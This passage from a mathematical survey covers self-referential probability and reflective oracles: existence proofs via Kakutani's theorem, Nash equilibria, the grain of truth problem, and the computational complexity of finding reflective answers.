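- F has a closed graph. Suppose that assignments qₙ converge to q, that each pₙ belongs to F(qₙ), and that the pₙ converge to p. If q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does qₙ(φ) once n is large enough. From then on, pₙ gives probability 1 to a < P(φ) < b, and therefore p does too.

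The last condition depends on the intervals being open. With closed intervals, the numbers qₙ(φ) could approach an endpoint from outside, and the agents with assignments pₙ might never be certain of the statement that an agent with assignment p must be certain of.

### How much of the fixed-point theorem is necessary

The scheme also implies Brouwer's theorem, so any existence proof must also establish what that theorem states. Let f be a continuous map of the unit square into itself, and suppose T can define f and prove it continuous. The diagonal lemma for two sentences gives a sentence A equivalent to "the first coordinate of f(P(A), P(B)) is greater than P(A)" and a sentence B equivalent to "the second coordinate of f(P(A), P(B)) is greater than P(B)".

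Suppose the first coordinate of f(p(A), p(B)) is greater than p(A). Since f is continuous, the same inequality holds at all nearby points, and the agent is certain that (P(A), P(B)) is one of them. It is therefore certain of A, so p(A) is 1. The first coordinate would then have to be greater than 1, which is impossible in the unit square. If the first coordinate were less than p(A), the agent would be certain that A is false, so p(A) would be 0 and the coordinate would have to be negative, which is also impossible. So the first coordinate equals p(A). The same argument works for B, so (p(A), p(B)) is a fixed point of f. With more sentences, the argument covers cubes of any finite dimension, and adding a description of f to T extends it to every continuous map.

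*Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that coherent probabilities are uncomputable even without self-reference, because they give every theorem probability 1. An oracle for coherent probabilities has PA degree, since knowing each probability to within 1/4 is enough to distinguish the theorems from the sentences that T refutes.

The uncomputability comes from the definition of coherence, and the reflection scheme adds nothing to it. If an assignment violates coherence or the reflection scheme, a program that reads ever better approximations to the assignment while searching for proofs in T will eventually find the violation. Assignments without violations are therefore like the infinite paths through a computable tree, so every oracle of PA degree can compute one, and by the low basis theorem some are limit-computable. The reflection scheme does, however, make a fixed-point argument necessary.

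### Why exact self-knowledge is impossible

Campbell-Moore (2016) proves in *Self-Referential Probability* that no coherent agent can know all its probabilities exactly. An agent has such knowledge if, for every sentence φ and number r, it is certain that P(φ) is at least r whenever p(φ) is at least r, and certain that P(φ) is less than r whenever p(φ) is less than r. Let π be a sentence that arithmetic proves equivalent to "P(π) is less than 1/2". If p(π) is at least 1/2, the agent is certain that P(π) is at least 1/2, so p(π) is 0, a contradiction. If p(π) is less than 1/2, the agent is certain that P(π) is less than 1/2, so p(π) is 1, which is also a contradiction.

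Under the reflection scheme, the agent keeps almost all of this self-knowledge. It is certain whether p(φ) is above or below r, except when p(φ) equals r. For π, the exception occurs at r = 1/2, because p(π) is exactly 1/2.

Such cases can also arise in ordinary situations, without artificial sentences. In an example that Campbell-Moore adapts from Hilary Greaves, Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her own probability of being promoted is below 1/2, and she can't fake low confidence. The philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga concluded that a rational agent in such a situation should not believe that she will be promoted if and only if her confidence is low. That response is not available for π, because the corresponding equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic.

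The philosopher Michael Caie used a similar contradiction to argue that rational agents need not be coherent. A common argument for coherence is that, for any incoherent beliefs, some coherent alternative is more accurate however the world turns out. Caie objects that Alice's beliefs affect how the world turns out, so when she evaluates a set of beliefs, she should consider only the outcomes that could occur if she held them. Campbell-Moore rejects this standard, showing that it can require agents to have negative probabilities or to give logically equivalent sentences different probabilities.

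It seems better to give up exact self-knowledge. One objection is that an agent that does not know its own beliefs will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even gross failures of self-knowledge need not have this effect, if the agent relates its beliefs to its beliefs about them in a suitably general way. The errors under the reflection scheme are infinitesimal, far smaller than the failures Roush considers.

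Even limited principles of self-knowledge can be too strong as axioms. Cieśliński and colleagues study a theory of probability in which every provable sentence provably has probability 1. They prove that the theory becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1". Their theory is consistent with the converse axiom, by which an agent that is certain of being certain of φ is certain of φ.

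### What a reflective agent still lacks

An agent can satisfy the reflection scheme without being able to know that it does. By quining, we can choose G to be the sentence "P(G) < 1". The scheme implies that if P(G) < 1, then the agent gives probability 1 to "P(G) < 1". Since that sentence is G itself, this implication becomes "if P(G) < 1, then P(G) = 1", which is equivalent to P(G) = 1. The scheme therefore requires the agent to give G probability 1. But if the agent were certain of the implication, it would be certain that P(G) = 1 and would have to give G probability 0. So the agent cannot be certain of the scheme in general, or even of this one case.

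This is a serious limitation for an agent deciding whether to build a successor that reasons as it does. The agent can't check every probability in advance, so it needs general reasons to trust the successor's judgements. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that a weaker assurance is also unavailable. No consistent extension S of their theory can prove that everything provable in S has probability 1, although this is true for any reasonable S. S proves that the sentence 0 = 1 has probability 0. If S also proved that everything provable in S has probability 1, it would also prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in S. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Replacing truth with probability therefore doesn't remove the obstacle to trusting a successor.

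The agent's beliefs about whole numbers also violate the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers up to n has it. The agent is certain that P(G) < 1, so it is certain that P(G) is at most 1 − 1/n for some whole number n. Yet for each particular n, it is certain that P(G) is greater than 1 − 1/n. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, observes that the construction by Christiano and colleagues and an earlier one by Hannes Leitgeb both "badly fail" the condition.

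However, the Gaifman condition forces the agent to give every true sentence of ordinary arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. A formula of arithmetic that defined these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that the probabilities are also undefinable in a language that adds empirical vocabulary to arithmetic, and explains that they can be defined only when restricted to a class of empirical sentences. An agent that met the Gaifman condition would therefore be far more uncomputable than one that meets the reflection scheme.

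The scheme is also too weak to guide decisions by itself. Suppose an agent can take 5 dollars or make a bet that pays 20 dollars if a fair coin lands heads, and it compares the expected payoffs conditional on each choice. If it is certain that it will not bet, it assigns at most infinitesimal probabilities to betting and to both betting and winning. The scheme does not constrain the ratio of two such probabilities, so the agent may believe that it would almost surely lose if it bet, and therefore take the 5 dollars, as it was certain it would.

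The scheme does not always give a unique answer. Campbell-Moore describes a yoga student who can do a handstand if and only if she believes, to degree at least 1/2, that she can. The corresponding sentence, equivalent to "my probability is at least 1/2", can have probability 0, 1/2 or 1. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a reflective assignment exists but gives no reason to prefer one over another.

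### Hierarchies, ranges and sequences

A hierarchy like Tarski's avoids all of this machinery. Each level has its own probability symbol for the sentences below it, so one can define the probabilities level by level, without a fixed-point theorem. The hierarchy can express a forecaster's claim that tonight's forecast has a 70% chance of giving an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. But it has no single symbol for all of an agent's probabilities. Campbell-Moore gives the example of Annie, who is certain that Billy is unsure about something. Annie's belief concerns all of Billy's beliefs, whatever their level, so no level of the hierarchy can express it.

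Campbell-Moore instead extends Kripke's method to probability. Each possible world in the construction has a probability distribution over all the worlds. At every stage, each world accepts some sentences, rejects others and leaves the rest undetermined. Suppose that one world's distribution gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three worlds, and that the first accepts ψ, the second rejects it and the third leaves it undetermined. The probability of ψ is then between 1/3 and 2/3, whatever happens in the third world. At the next stage, the world with this distribution can accept "P(ψ) is at least 0.3" and reject "P(ψ) is at least 0.7", but it must leave "P(ψ) is at least 0.5" undetermined.

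As in Kripke's construction, the map from one stage to the next is monotone, so iterating it leads to a fixed point. The proof is much more elementary than Kakutani's theorem, since showing that the map is monotone takes only a short induction. If the underlying distributions are countably additive, the fixed point also satisfies a version of the Gaifman condition.

The drawback is that some sentences have only a range of probabilities, which for the liar sentence is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The disjunction of the liar and its negation also remains undetermined, though it is a logical truth, so the agent is not coherent in the classical sense. The agent still has a modified form of self-knowledge, in that if it is *true* that P(φ) is at least r, the agent is certain of it. This principle does not apply to π when r is 1/2, because neither "P(π) is at least 1/2" nor its negation counts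 as true.

The simpler proof does not make the agent more computable. In Campbell-Moore's construction, every world contains the standard whole numbers, so the fixed point gives probability 1 to every true sentence of ordinary arithmetic and 0 to every false one. No arithmetical formula can therefore define the fixed point. This particular uncomputability comes from the choice of worlds, not from the iteration.

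One can restore classical logic by describing the agent's beliefs with a set of coherent probability assignments. Assigning the sentence π a probability of 0 makes it true, so its probability should be 1, and assigning it 1 makes it false, so its probability should be 0. Neither value is stable, but the set {0, 1} is, because the update only swaps its members. Campbell-Moore treats the ease of this extension as an argument for imprecise probabilities. But a set containing both 0 and 1 gives the agent no guidance on how to bet on π. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, accepts a similar consequence and argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement on sentences like π.

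Another approach keeps classical logic and precise probabilities but gives up a fixed interpretation of the language. In the revision theory of truth, one starts with any guess about which sentences are true and revises it repeatedly through a transfinite sequence of stages. The liar sentence keeps alternating between true and false. In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018) define a sentence's probability as the frequency with which it holds in such a sequence. With suitable constraints, φ and "φ is true" have the same probability.

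Running the sequence requires no fixed-point theorem, but the frequency with which many sentences hold never converges. To give φ and "φ is true" equal probability, one of Campbell-Moore's constructions uses Banach limits, which assign a kind of average to every bounded sequence, including those without an ordinary limit. The usual proof that Banach limits exist is non-constructive, so this construction replaces a fixed-point theorem with another powerful theorem.

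## Reflective oracles and the proof that they exist

An agent that satisfies the reflection scheme is almost exactly right about its own probabilities, but the scheme alone doesn't specify how the agent should act. Fallenstein and colleagues applied the same idea to programs that make choices. Their reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it, and its answers are correct except when a probability equals the threshold it is asked about.

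### The definition

The programs here can toss coins with any rational bias and call the oracle O. Each call names a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. O answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. For programs that are certain to halt and return 0 or 1, O is reflective if it meets two conditions:

- If M returns 1 with probability above p, then O(M, p) is certain to be 1.
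- If M returns 1 with probability below p, then O(M, p) is certain to be 0.

If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer or choose between them at random, with any bias. M may call O, even to ask about M itself. Every call uses fresh randomness, so the probability that O answers 1 to each query describes O completely.

A program can use O to find the output probability of any such M to any precision. It first asks about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval this way. If the true probability is exactly 1/2, either answer leaves it in the remaining interval, because 1/2 is an endpoint of both halves.

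### Programs that contradict the oracle

Let L be a program that gets its own text by quining, calls O(L, 1/2), and returns the opposite of the answer. If O answers 1 with probability x, then L returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

Suppose x is less than 1/2. Then L returns 1 with probability above 1/2, so O must answer 1 for certain, which makes x equal to 1. If x is more than 1/2, L returns 1 with probability below 1/2, so O must answer 0 for certain, which makes x equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x is 1/2. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must give L this answer. The definition allows any answer at the threshold, but only this one is consistent with L's behaviour.

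Two different answers to the same query reveal that a probability is exactly at the threshold, so someone might write a program to exploit the randomness. Let D call O(D, 1/2) twice and return 0 only if both answers are 1. If each answer is 1 with probability x, D returns 1 with probability 1 − x². By the same reasoning as before, this must equal 1/2, so the oracle's answers are now biased, with x = 1/√2, or about 0.71.

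Other programs allow more than one value of x. If a program returns O's answer about itself at threshold 1/2, then x can be 0, 1/2 or 1, as with the yoga student. There are therefore many reflective oracles.

### The existence proof

A reflective oracle must meet its conditions for infinitely many programs at once, and these programs can query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate oracle with two functions. query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p), and eval(M) is a proposed value for the probability that M returns 1. The proof treats a partly run program, together with the contents of its memory, as another program, so one step of computation turns M into a program N.

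For each candidate (query, eval), the proof defines a set of permitted revisions (query′, eval′). The value of query′(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is above p and 0 if eval(M) is below p. It can be anything from 0 to 1 if eval(M) equals p. The value of eval′(M) depends on M's first step:

| First step of M | Condition on eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| M halts and returns 0 or 1 | It equals the output |
| M halts with any other output | It can be anything from 0 to 1 |
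| M makes an ordinary step and becomes N | It equals eval(N) |
| M tosses a coin and becomes N with probability r, otherwise N′ | It equals r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′) |
| M makes a call that gets the answer 1 with probability q, and becomes N after a 1 or N′ after a 0 | It equals q·eval(N) + (1 − q)·eval(N′), where query supplies q |

A fixed point is a candidate that is one of its own permitted revisions. At a fixed point, eval(M) is at least the probability that M returns 1 within t steps, for every t. This is trivial for t = 0. If it is true of all programs for some t, it is also true for t + 1, because eval(M) averages the values of the programs that M can become after one step. In the same way, eval(M) is at most 1 minus the probability that M returns 0 within t steps. If M is certain to return 0 or 1, the two bounds meet as t grows, so eval(M) is the probability that M returns 1.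 The conditions on query then make the oracle reflective.

If M can run forever, the bounds differ, and eval(M) can lie anywhere between them. For a program that keeps returning to the same state, the only condition is that eval(M) equals itself, so any value is allowed. In effect, the oracle divides the probability that M runs forever arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1, as if M always halted.

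The remaining step is to show that a fixed point exists. As with the reflection scheme, candidates are points in an infinite-dimensional cube, which is compact and convex. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem therefore applies if the sets of permitted revisions meet its conditions. Given a candidate, each entry of a revision either has one required value or can take any value from 0 to 1, so the permitted revisions form a non-empty, convex box. The products in the table do not affect this, because they contain only entries of the current candidate.

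The graph must also be closed. Each condition on eval′ is an equation between a few entries that uses only sums and products, so it still holds in the limit. As in the reflection scheme, the conditions on query′ hold in the limit because they apply only when eval(M) is strictly above or below p. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a fixed point.

The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which allows sets of values, instead of a version of Brouwer's, because the required value of query′(M, p) jumps from 0 to 1 as eval(M) rises past p. If the rules required the answer 0 at equality, each candidate would have a definite answer to every query, but there would be no fixed point, because neither definite answer about L is consistent. Permitting every value at equality fills the jump with a vertical segment, which contains the solution x = 1/2.

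The conditions on eval′ cause no such difficulty, since they are continuous and one could assign a fixed value to outputs other than 0 and 1. If the definition let the probability of a yes rise continuously over a narrow band around p, an infinite-dimensional version of Brouwer's theorem would be enough. The proof therefore needs set-valued maps because the oracle must give definite answers right up to the threshold.

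The proof also works if one fixes the answers to some queries in advance and requires the oracle to be reflective only on the rest.

### An agent that makes one call

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions by the consequences they would cause. Suppose the agent can take action 0 or 1. A world program W(a) simulates what would happen if the agent took action a, and the agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. W can involve chance, uncertainty about the laws of physics, and other agents, but it must be certain to halt.

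Let E be a program that runs W(0) and W(1), computes the utilities u₀ and u₁ of the outcomes, and returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent calls O(E, 1/2) and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. For example, if action 0 pays 20 dollars and action 1 pays 15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, then E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the 20 dollars. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, but either choice is then optimal.

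The agent passes E's text to the oracle instead of running E, so it halts after one call, and other programs can safely simulate it. This avoids the endless regress that occurs when two players run each other's code. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

### Why several such agents play a Nash equilibrium

If there are several agents, each agent's world program contains the others. Let Eᵢ be the comparison program for agent i. Agent i chooses action 1 with the probability that O answers 1 to (Eᵢ, 1/2). O is reflective on this query exactly when agent i chooses only actions that are best given what the others do. So if O is reflective on all these queries, the agents play a Nash equilibrium.

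In matching pennies, suppose the first player chooses heads (action 1) with probability x and the second does so with probability y. The first player wins if the coins match, so heads has expected utility y and tails has 1 − y. E₁ therefore returns 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2, which is y. For the second player, heads has expected utility 1 − x and tails has x, so E₂ returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

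If y were above 1/2, the oracle would have to give the first player the answer 1, so x would be 1. E₂ would then never return 1, and the oracle would have to give the second player the answer 0, so y would be 0. If y were below 1/2, x would be 0, and y would have to be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so y is 1/2. If x were not also 1/2, the second player would have a strictly better action and y would be 0 or 1. Both players therefore choose heads with probability 1/2. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, since neither program tosses a coin when it makes its choice.

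Some games have several equilibria. If both players win when their coins match, they can both choose heads, both choose tails, or both choose at random with equal probabilities. Every reflective oracle selects one equilibrium, and for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that selects it, since one can fix the answers about E₁ and E₂ in advance. The players never have to work out which equilibrium to expect, because they share an oracle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, find a shared oracle hard to justify for separate agents. They consider it more sensible for a single agent that models itself, and suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture.

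### The grain of truth problem

Players usually don't know each other's programs and have to learn how their opponents behave. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who repeat a known game forever, each choosing what is best according to their own beliefs. They proved that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player assigns positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies that the others actually use.

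It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class they face. Leike and colleagues give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set time or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. A player who expects such an opponent does best by cooperating until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, then defecting forever, which is also a strategy in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best response. A Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the strategies it considers, for the same reason that Legg's predictors cannot learn the sequences built to defeat them.

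In 2016, Leike and colleagues proposed the class of all strategies that a program can compute with a given reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and they supplied one. Their proof has two main parts.

The first part shows that the class contains a best response to each environment that is computable with the oracle. A program can estimate the value of each action to any desired precision, but no estimate can establish that two values are exactly equal. So the program uses the oracle for the final comparison, as the one-call agent does.

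The second part shows that the class contains a strategy ζ that represents uncertainty about the whole class. For every strategy π in the class, there is a positive constant c such that ζ gives each sequence of moves at least c times the probability that π gives it. The natural candidate is a weighted average of all the strategies. But the usual weights, which favour short programs, add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues use a program that obtains its own text, calls the oracle to find its own probabilities after the oracle has filled any gaps, and divides by them. There is no regress because the program calls the oracle instead of simulating itself.

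Players who start with ζ as their belief about each opponent therefore meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition, so they come close to a Nash equilibrium when they play a known game repeatedly. In matching pennies, if they care little about future rounds, they end up choosing heads about half the time. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so these strategies can be limit-computable too.

### How the solution avoids earlier impossibility results

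John Nachbar had proved, for a range of repeated games that includes matching pennies, that no class of strategies can meet all four of the following conditions. The first three are that the players learn to predict each other, that the class is closed under simple changes such as renaming the actions, and that every player has a nearly best response in the class. The fourth is that every randomized strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only takes actions that the randomized strategy takes with at least some fixed probability.

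Wyeth and colleagues show with a diagonal argument that the reflective class violates the fourth condition. They number all programs and define a strategy that, on move t, queries the oracle for the action program t is more likely to take, and then takes the other one. If program t is a deterministic strategy, its action on move t is one that the new strategy never takes on that move. So the new strategy has no deterministic counterpart in the class.

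Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection. If nature changes the payoffs in matching pennies by small random real numbers, the two actions almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players almost never randomize. But players who don't randomize can't both predict each other and both respond optimally. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it can't include arbitrary real-valued changes. They add that the oracle can make the two actions exactly equal in value through the probabilities it assigns to programs that never halt. This answers the objection within the model, but the players' randomization then depends on exact ties, which the oracle can create by assigning probabilities that have no other justification.

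A grain of truth is also not enough to make players learn nearly best responses if they don't know which game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could win two thirds by always playing tails. It never tries this because its prior beliefs make it nearly certain that any deviation would lead to zero reward forever. If the players instead use Thompson sampling, they draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act on it for a while, and then draw again. At any late time, each player is then very likely to be playing a nearly best response.

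### A predictor that belongs to its own class

The construction of ζ is also useful for pure prediction. The ideal predictor for all computable sources of data is not itself computable. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that no deterministic oracle solves this problem, because the best predictor for programs that use the oracle needs a stronger oracle, and so on. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class it predicts.

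Kusum uses this to show that the predictor can learn patterns that cover only part of the data. Suppose that each even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this pattern, though rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem. The reflective predictor's class of hypotheses includes one in which each even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits have whatever probabilities the predictor itself assigns, because programs in the class can read the predictor's forecasts.

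The predictor's total loss can therefore exceed the hypothesis's only by a limited amount, which depends on the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the bit that occurs. The two forecasts are identical on the odd bits, so the whole difference comes from the even bits, where the hypothesis has no loss. If the limit is 20 bits, for example, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times. Kusum extends the argument to models that specify only a range for each probability.

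### Agents that predict their own actions

Planning many moves ahead takes a lot of computation. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. It chooses the action that would be best if it later acted as its self-model predicts. As the self-model learns from these choices, it comes to represent an agent that looks one step ahead. Choosing the best action given that model's predictions then amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on.

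Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's own policy was among those its self-model considered, but they did not construct a class of policies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues show that it holds for the reflective class. Convergence to optimal behaviour also requires that the self-model's estimates not be much less accurate for actions the agent doesn't expect to take than for actions it does. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) show in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this condition fails for Solomonoff-style mixtures. They avoid the problem by making the agent plan further ahead as time passes.

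Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that treat themselves and their environment as one program, and regard their own actions as evidence about similar agents. Such an agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself because it expects the copy to do the same, even though the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. These agents can be built with reflective oracles, so the Nash play in the earlier results depends on causal decision theory as well as the oracle.

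They also propose a variant of the oracle that answers questions only about the agent's own predictor. This predictor, the reflective universal inductor, is a weighted mixture of programs that can call the oracle, so the definition is circular again. The existence proof uses query and eval functions and the same infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, but eval′ must now equal the mixture's actual probability under the oracle described by query, without any arbitrary share for programs that never halt. The proof therefore must show that this probability depends continuously on the oracle's answers.

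Without further restrictions, a program's halting probability need not vary continuously with the oracle's answer probabilities. Consider a program that asks the oracle one question after another and halts at the first yes. If each of the first n questions gets a yes with probability c/n, and later questions never do, the program halts with probability 1 − (1 − c/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches 1 − e^(−c), while the probability of a yes to each question approaches 0. But if the oracle always answers no, the program never halts. The proof by Fallenstein and colleagues still covers this program, because eval can take any value for a program that never halts, including 1 − e^(−c).

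Meulemans and colleagues exclude such programs by requiring a program to set a maximum number of oracle calls, N, for each bit of output before it makes the first call. With any oracle, a sequence of N answers is at most 2^N times as likely as it would be if the oracle answered by tossing a fair coin. Very long runs that are rare enough with the coin-tossing oracle are therefore rare with every oracle. The remaining runs involve only finitely many queries, so their total probability varies continuously with the answers.

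Under this restriction, agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. They must also all share one prior, because the oracle answers questions only about a mixture with that prior. Reflective oracles allow unlimited planning and different priors, but their mixtures include the arbitrary values for programs that never halt. Meulemans and colleagues note that the predictor still converges to the truth when the actual environment never gets stuck.

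## Whether reflective oracles can do without a fixed-point theorem

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist by applying Kakutani's theorem in infinitely many dimensions. How strong a theorem is needed depends on how many programs the oracle covers. For a finite set of queries, finding a reflective oracle amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium, which a computer can do, though perhaps very slowly. For all programs together, the existence of a reflective oracle is equivalent to weak König's lemma, and so to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

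### From oracles to equilibria and back

Agents that choose by asking the oracle to compare their actions play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on those comparisons. Any proof that reflective oracles exist therefore also proves that every finite game with rational payoffs has a Nash equilibrium.

For the converse, Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of n queries that is closed (its programs call the oracle only on queries in the set) and bounded (each program makes at most a fixed number B of calls). They construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, in which every Nash equilibrium gives an oracle that is reflective on the whole set.

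Take the program D, which calls O(D, 1/2) twice and returns 0 only if both answers are 1. With one query and two calls, the game has five players. A main player represents the oracle and chooses action 1 with probability s, which is the probability that O answers 1. Two copy players represent the two calls. For action 0, the main player always receives 1/2, the threshold. For action 1, it receives 0 if both copies choose action 1, and 1 otherwise. If each copy also chooses action 1 with probability s, the main player receives 1 − s² on average for action 1, which is the probability that D returns 1. So the main player prefers action 1 when this probability is above the threshold and action 0 when it is below, as a reflective oracle must. In equilibrium, s is 1/√2.

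The other two players, called auxiliaries, make the copies imitate the main player. Each copy scores a point by making the same choice as its auxiliary. The auxiliary scores a point if its choice matches the main player's and the copy's does not. Suppose the main player chooses 1 with probability q and the copy chooses 1 with probability p. The auxiliary then expects p(1 − q) from choosing 0 and q(1 − p) from choosing 1, a difference of p − q. If p were greater than q, the auxiliary would always choose 0, so the copy would too, making p equal to 0 and contradicting p > q. If p were less than q, the same reasoning would make p equal to 1, which is also a contradiction, so p equals q.

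If a program makes at most B calls to the oracle, its probability of returning 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities. The main players' payoffs reproduce these polynomials term by term, with the copies representing repeated calls.

### How hard the answers are to find

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so finding reflective answers is PPAD-hard. For each pair of a player's actions, one can write a short program that compares their payoffs. Each agent starts with its first action, asks the oracle to compare it with the second, keeps the better one, and continues through the list. If each player has m actions, the two players together need fewer than m² comparison programs. A fast method for finding reflective answers about these programs would therefore also find equilibria quickly.

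The conversion from oracles to games is less efficient. A program that makes 50 calls can receive any of 2⁵⁰ sequences of answers, so the polynomial for its output may have too many terms to write down. If the programs make few calls and toss few coins, the game is small, and finding approximate answers is a problem in PPAD.

Exact answers can be irrational, as in games with three or more players, and this can make them harder to find. D's answer, for example, is 1/√2, even though D tosses no coins and its threshold is rational. An approximate oracle only has to be right when a probability differs from the threshold by more than some tolerance, and agents that use it play an approximate equilibrium. Finding such an equilibrium is still PPAD-hard if the tolerance must shrink as the game grows. For two players and a fixed tolerance, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found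 a much faster method in 2003. They proved that some approximate equilibrium mixes only about log m actions per player, so it is enough to search mixtures of that size.

The finite case is computable, though the computation may be slow. The oracle's answers must satisfy finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and Tarski's algorithm decides whether such a system has a solution in the real numbers. One can also use it to find a solution to any precision.

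PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case, and many sets of queries are easy. If each program queries only programs earlier in some list, one can work out the answers in order without any fixed point. Queries are also easy if changing answers from 0 to 1 never makes a program less likely to return 1. One can then start with every answer at 0 and keep changing answers to 1 as their programs rise above the threshold. No answer has to change back, so n queries need at most n changes. In the game where both players win if their coins match, this process ends immediately with both choosing tails. Matching pennies does not fit this case, because the second player responds to more heads with fewer heads. But it is a zero-sum game, and linear programming, a fast method for problems made up of linear inequalities, solves all such games.

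### Programs that may never halt

A full reflective oracle must answer queries about every program, including those that never halt. Suppose that the oracle is available as a table, from which one can read the probability of a yes to each query to any precision. Let M be an ordinary program that returns 0, returns 1 or runs forever. The table then solves a task that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named consistent guessing, which is to state M's output if it has one and otherwise to give either answer:

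1. Look up the probability that O answers 1 to the query (M, 1/2), to within 1/4.
2. If M returns 1, the true value is 1, so the approximation is at least 3/4. If M returns 0, the true value is 0, so the approximation is at most 1/4.
3. Guess 1 if the approximation is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

No ordinary program can make consistent guesses about all programs, because another program could obtain the guess about itself and return the opposite.

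Consistent guesses are enough to follow an infinite path through any computable infinite tree of binary strings. At each string, starting from the root, a machine M examines the two continuations to greater and greater depths. If one runs out of descendants while the other still has some, M returns the digit that leads to the other. M therefore finds the right digit when only one continuation lies on an infinite path. When both do, M never halts, and either guess stays on an infinite path. An oracle that can find an infinite path through every such tree has PA degree, so every reflective oracle, given as a table, has PA degree.

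The difficulty remains even if we ignore programs that may never halt, because exact thresholds lead to the same result. Let N toss a fair coin until it lands heads, then run M for as many steps as there were tosses. If M has returned an answer by then, N returns that answer. Otherwise, N tosses the coin again and returns 0 or 1 depending on the result. N is certain to halt. If M halts after T steps, N returns M's answer with probability 1/2 + 2^(−T). If M never halts, N returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The query (N, 1/2) therefore also gives a consistent guess about M.

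An approximate oracle might give a wrong answer about N when T is large, but it must still give the right answer about M, which returns 1 with probability 0 or 1 if it halts. A tolerance around the threshold is therefore not enough to make a full oracle computable.

Some reflective oracles are much more powerful than this argument requires. Wyeth and colleagues explain that one can choose any answers about programs that never halt and still extend them to a reflective oracle. The answers about an infinite list of endless loops could therefore encode the solution to the halting problem, or to any other problem.

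### A search through partial oracles

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Their method searches a tree of finite approximations. They arrange all queries in a list. A partial oracle of level k assigns each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 2^(−k). A partial oracle of level k + 1 extends it if none of the first k probabilities changes by more than 2^(−k−1).

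To test a partial oracle, one runs the programs in the first k queries for at most k steps each. When a program calls the oracle on one of these queries, the test lowers the probability of each answer by 2^(−k−1) and stops the program without output in the remaining cases. It also stops programs that run out of time or ask about a later query. The resulting probabilities of returning 0 and 1 are therefore underestimates. A partial oracle passes if it meets two conditions for each query (M, p) among the first k:

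- If the underestimate for returning 1 is already above p, the answer must be 1 with certainty.
- If the underestimate for returning 0 is already above 1 − p, the answer must be 0 with certainty.

For example, let L be the program that returns the opposite of the oracle's answer about L. Once k is large enough for L to finish, 1/2 is the only multiple of 2^(−k) that passes the test for the query (L, 1/2).

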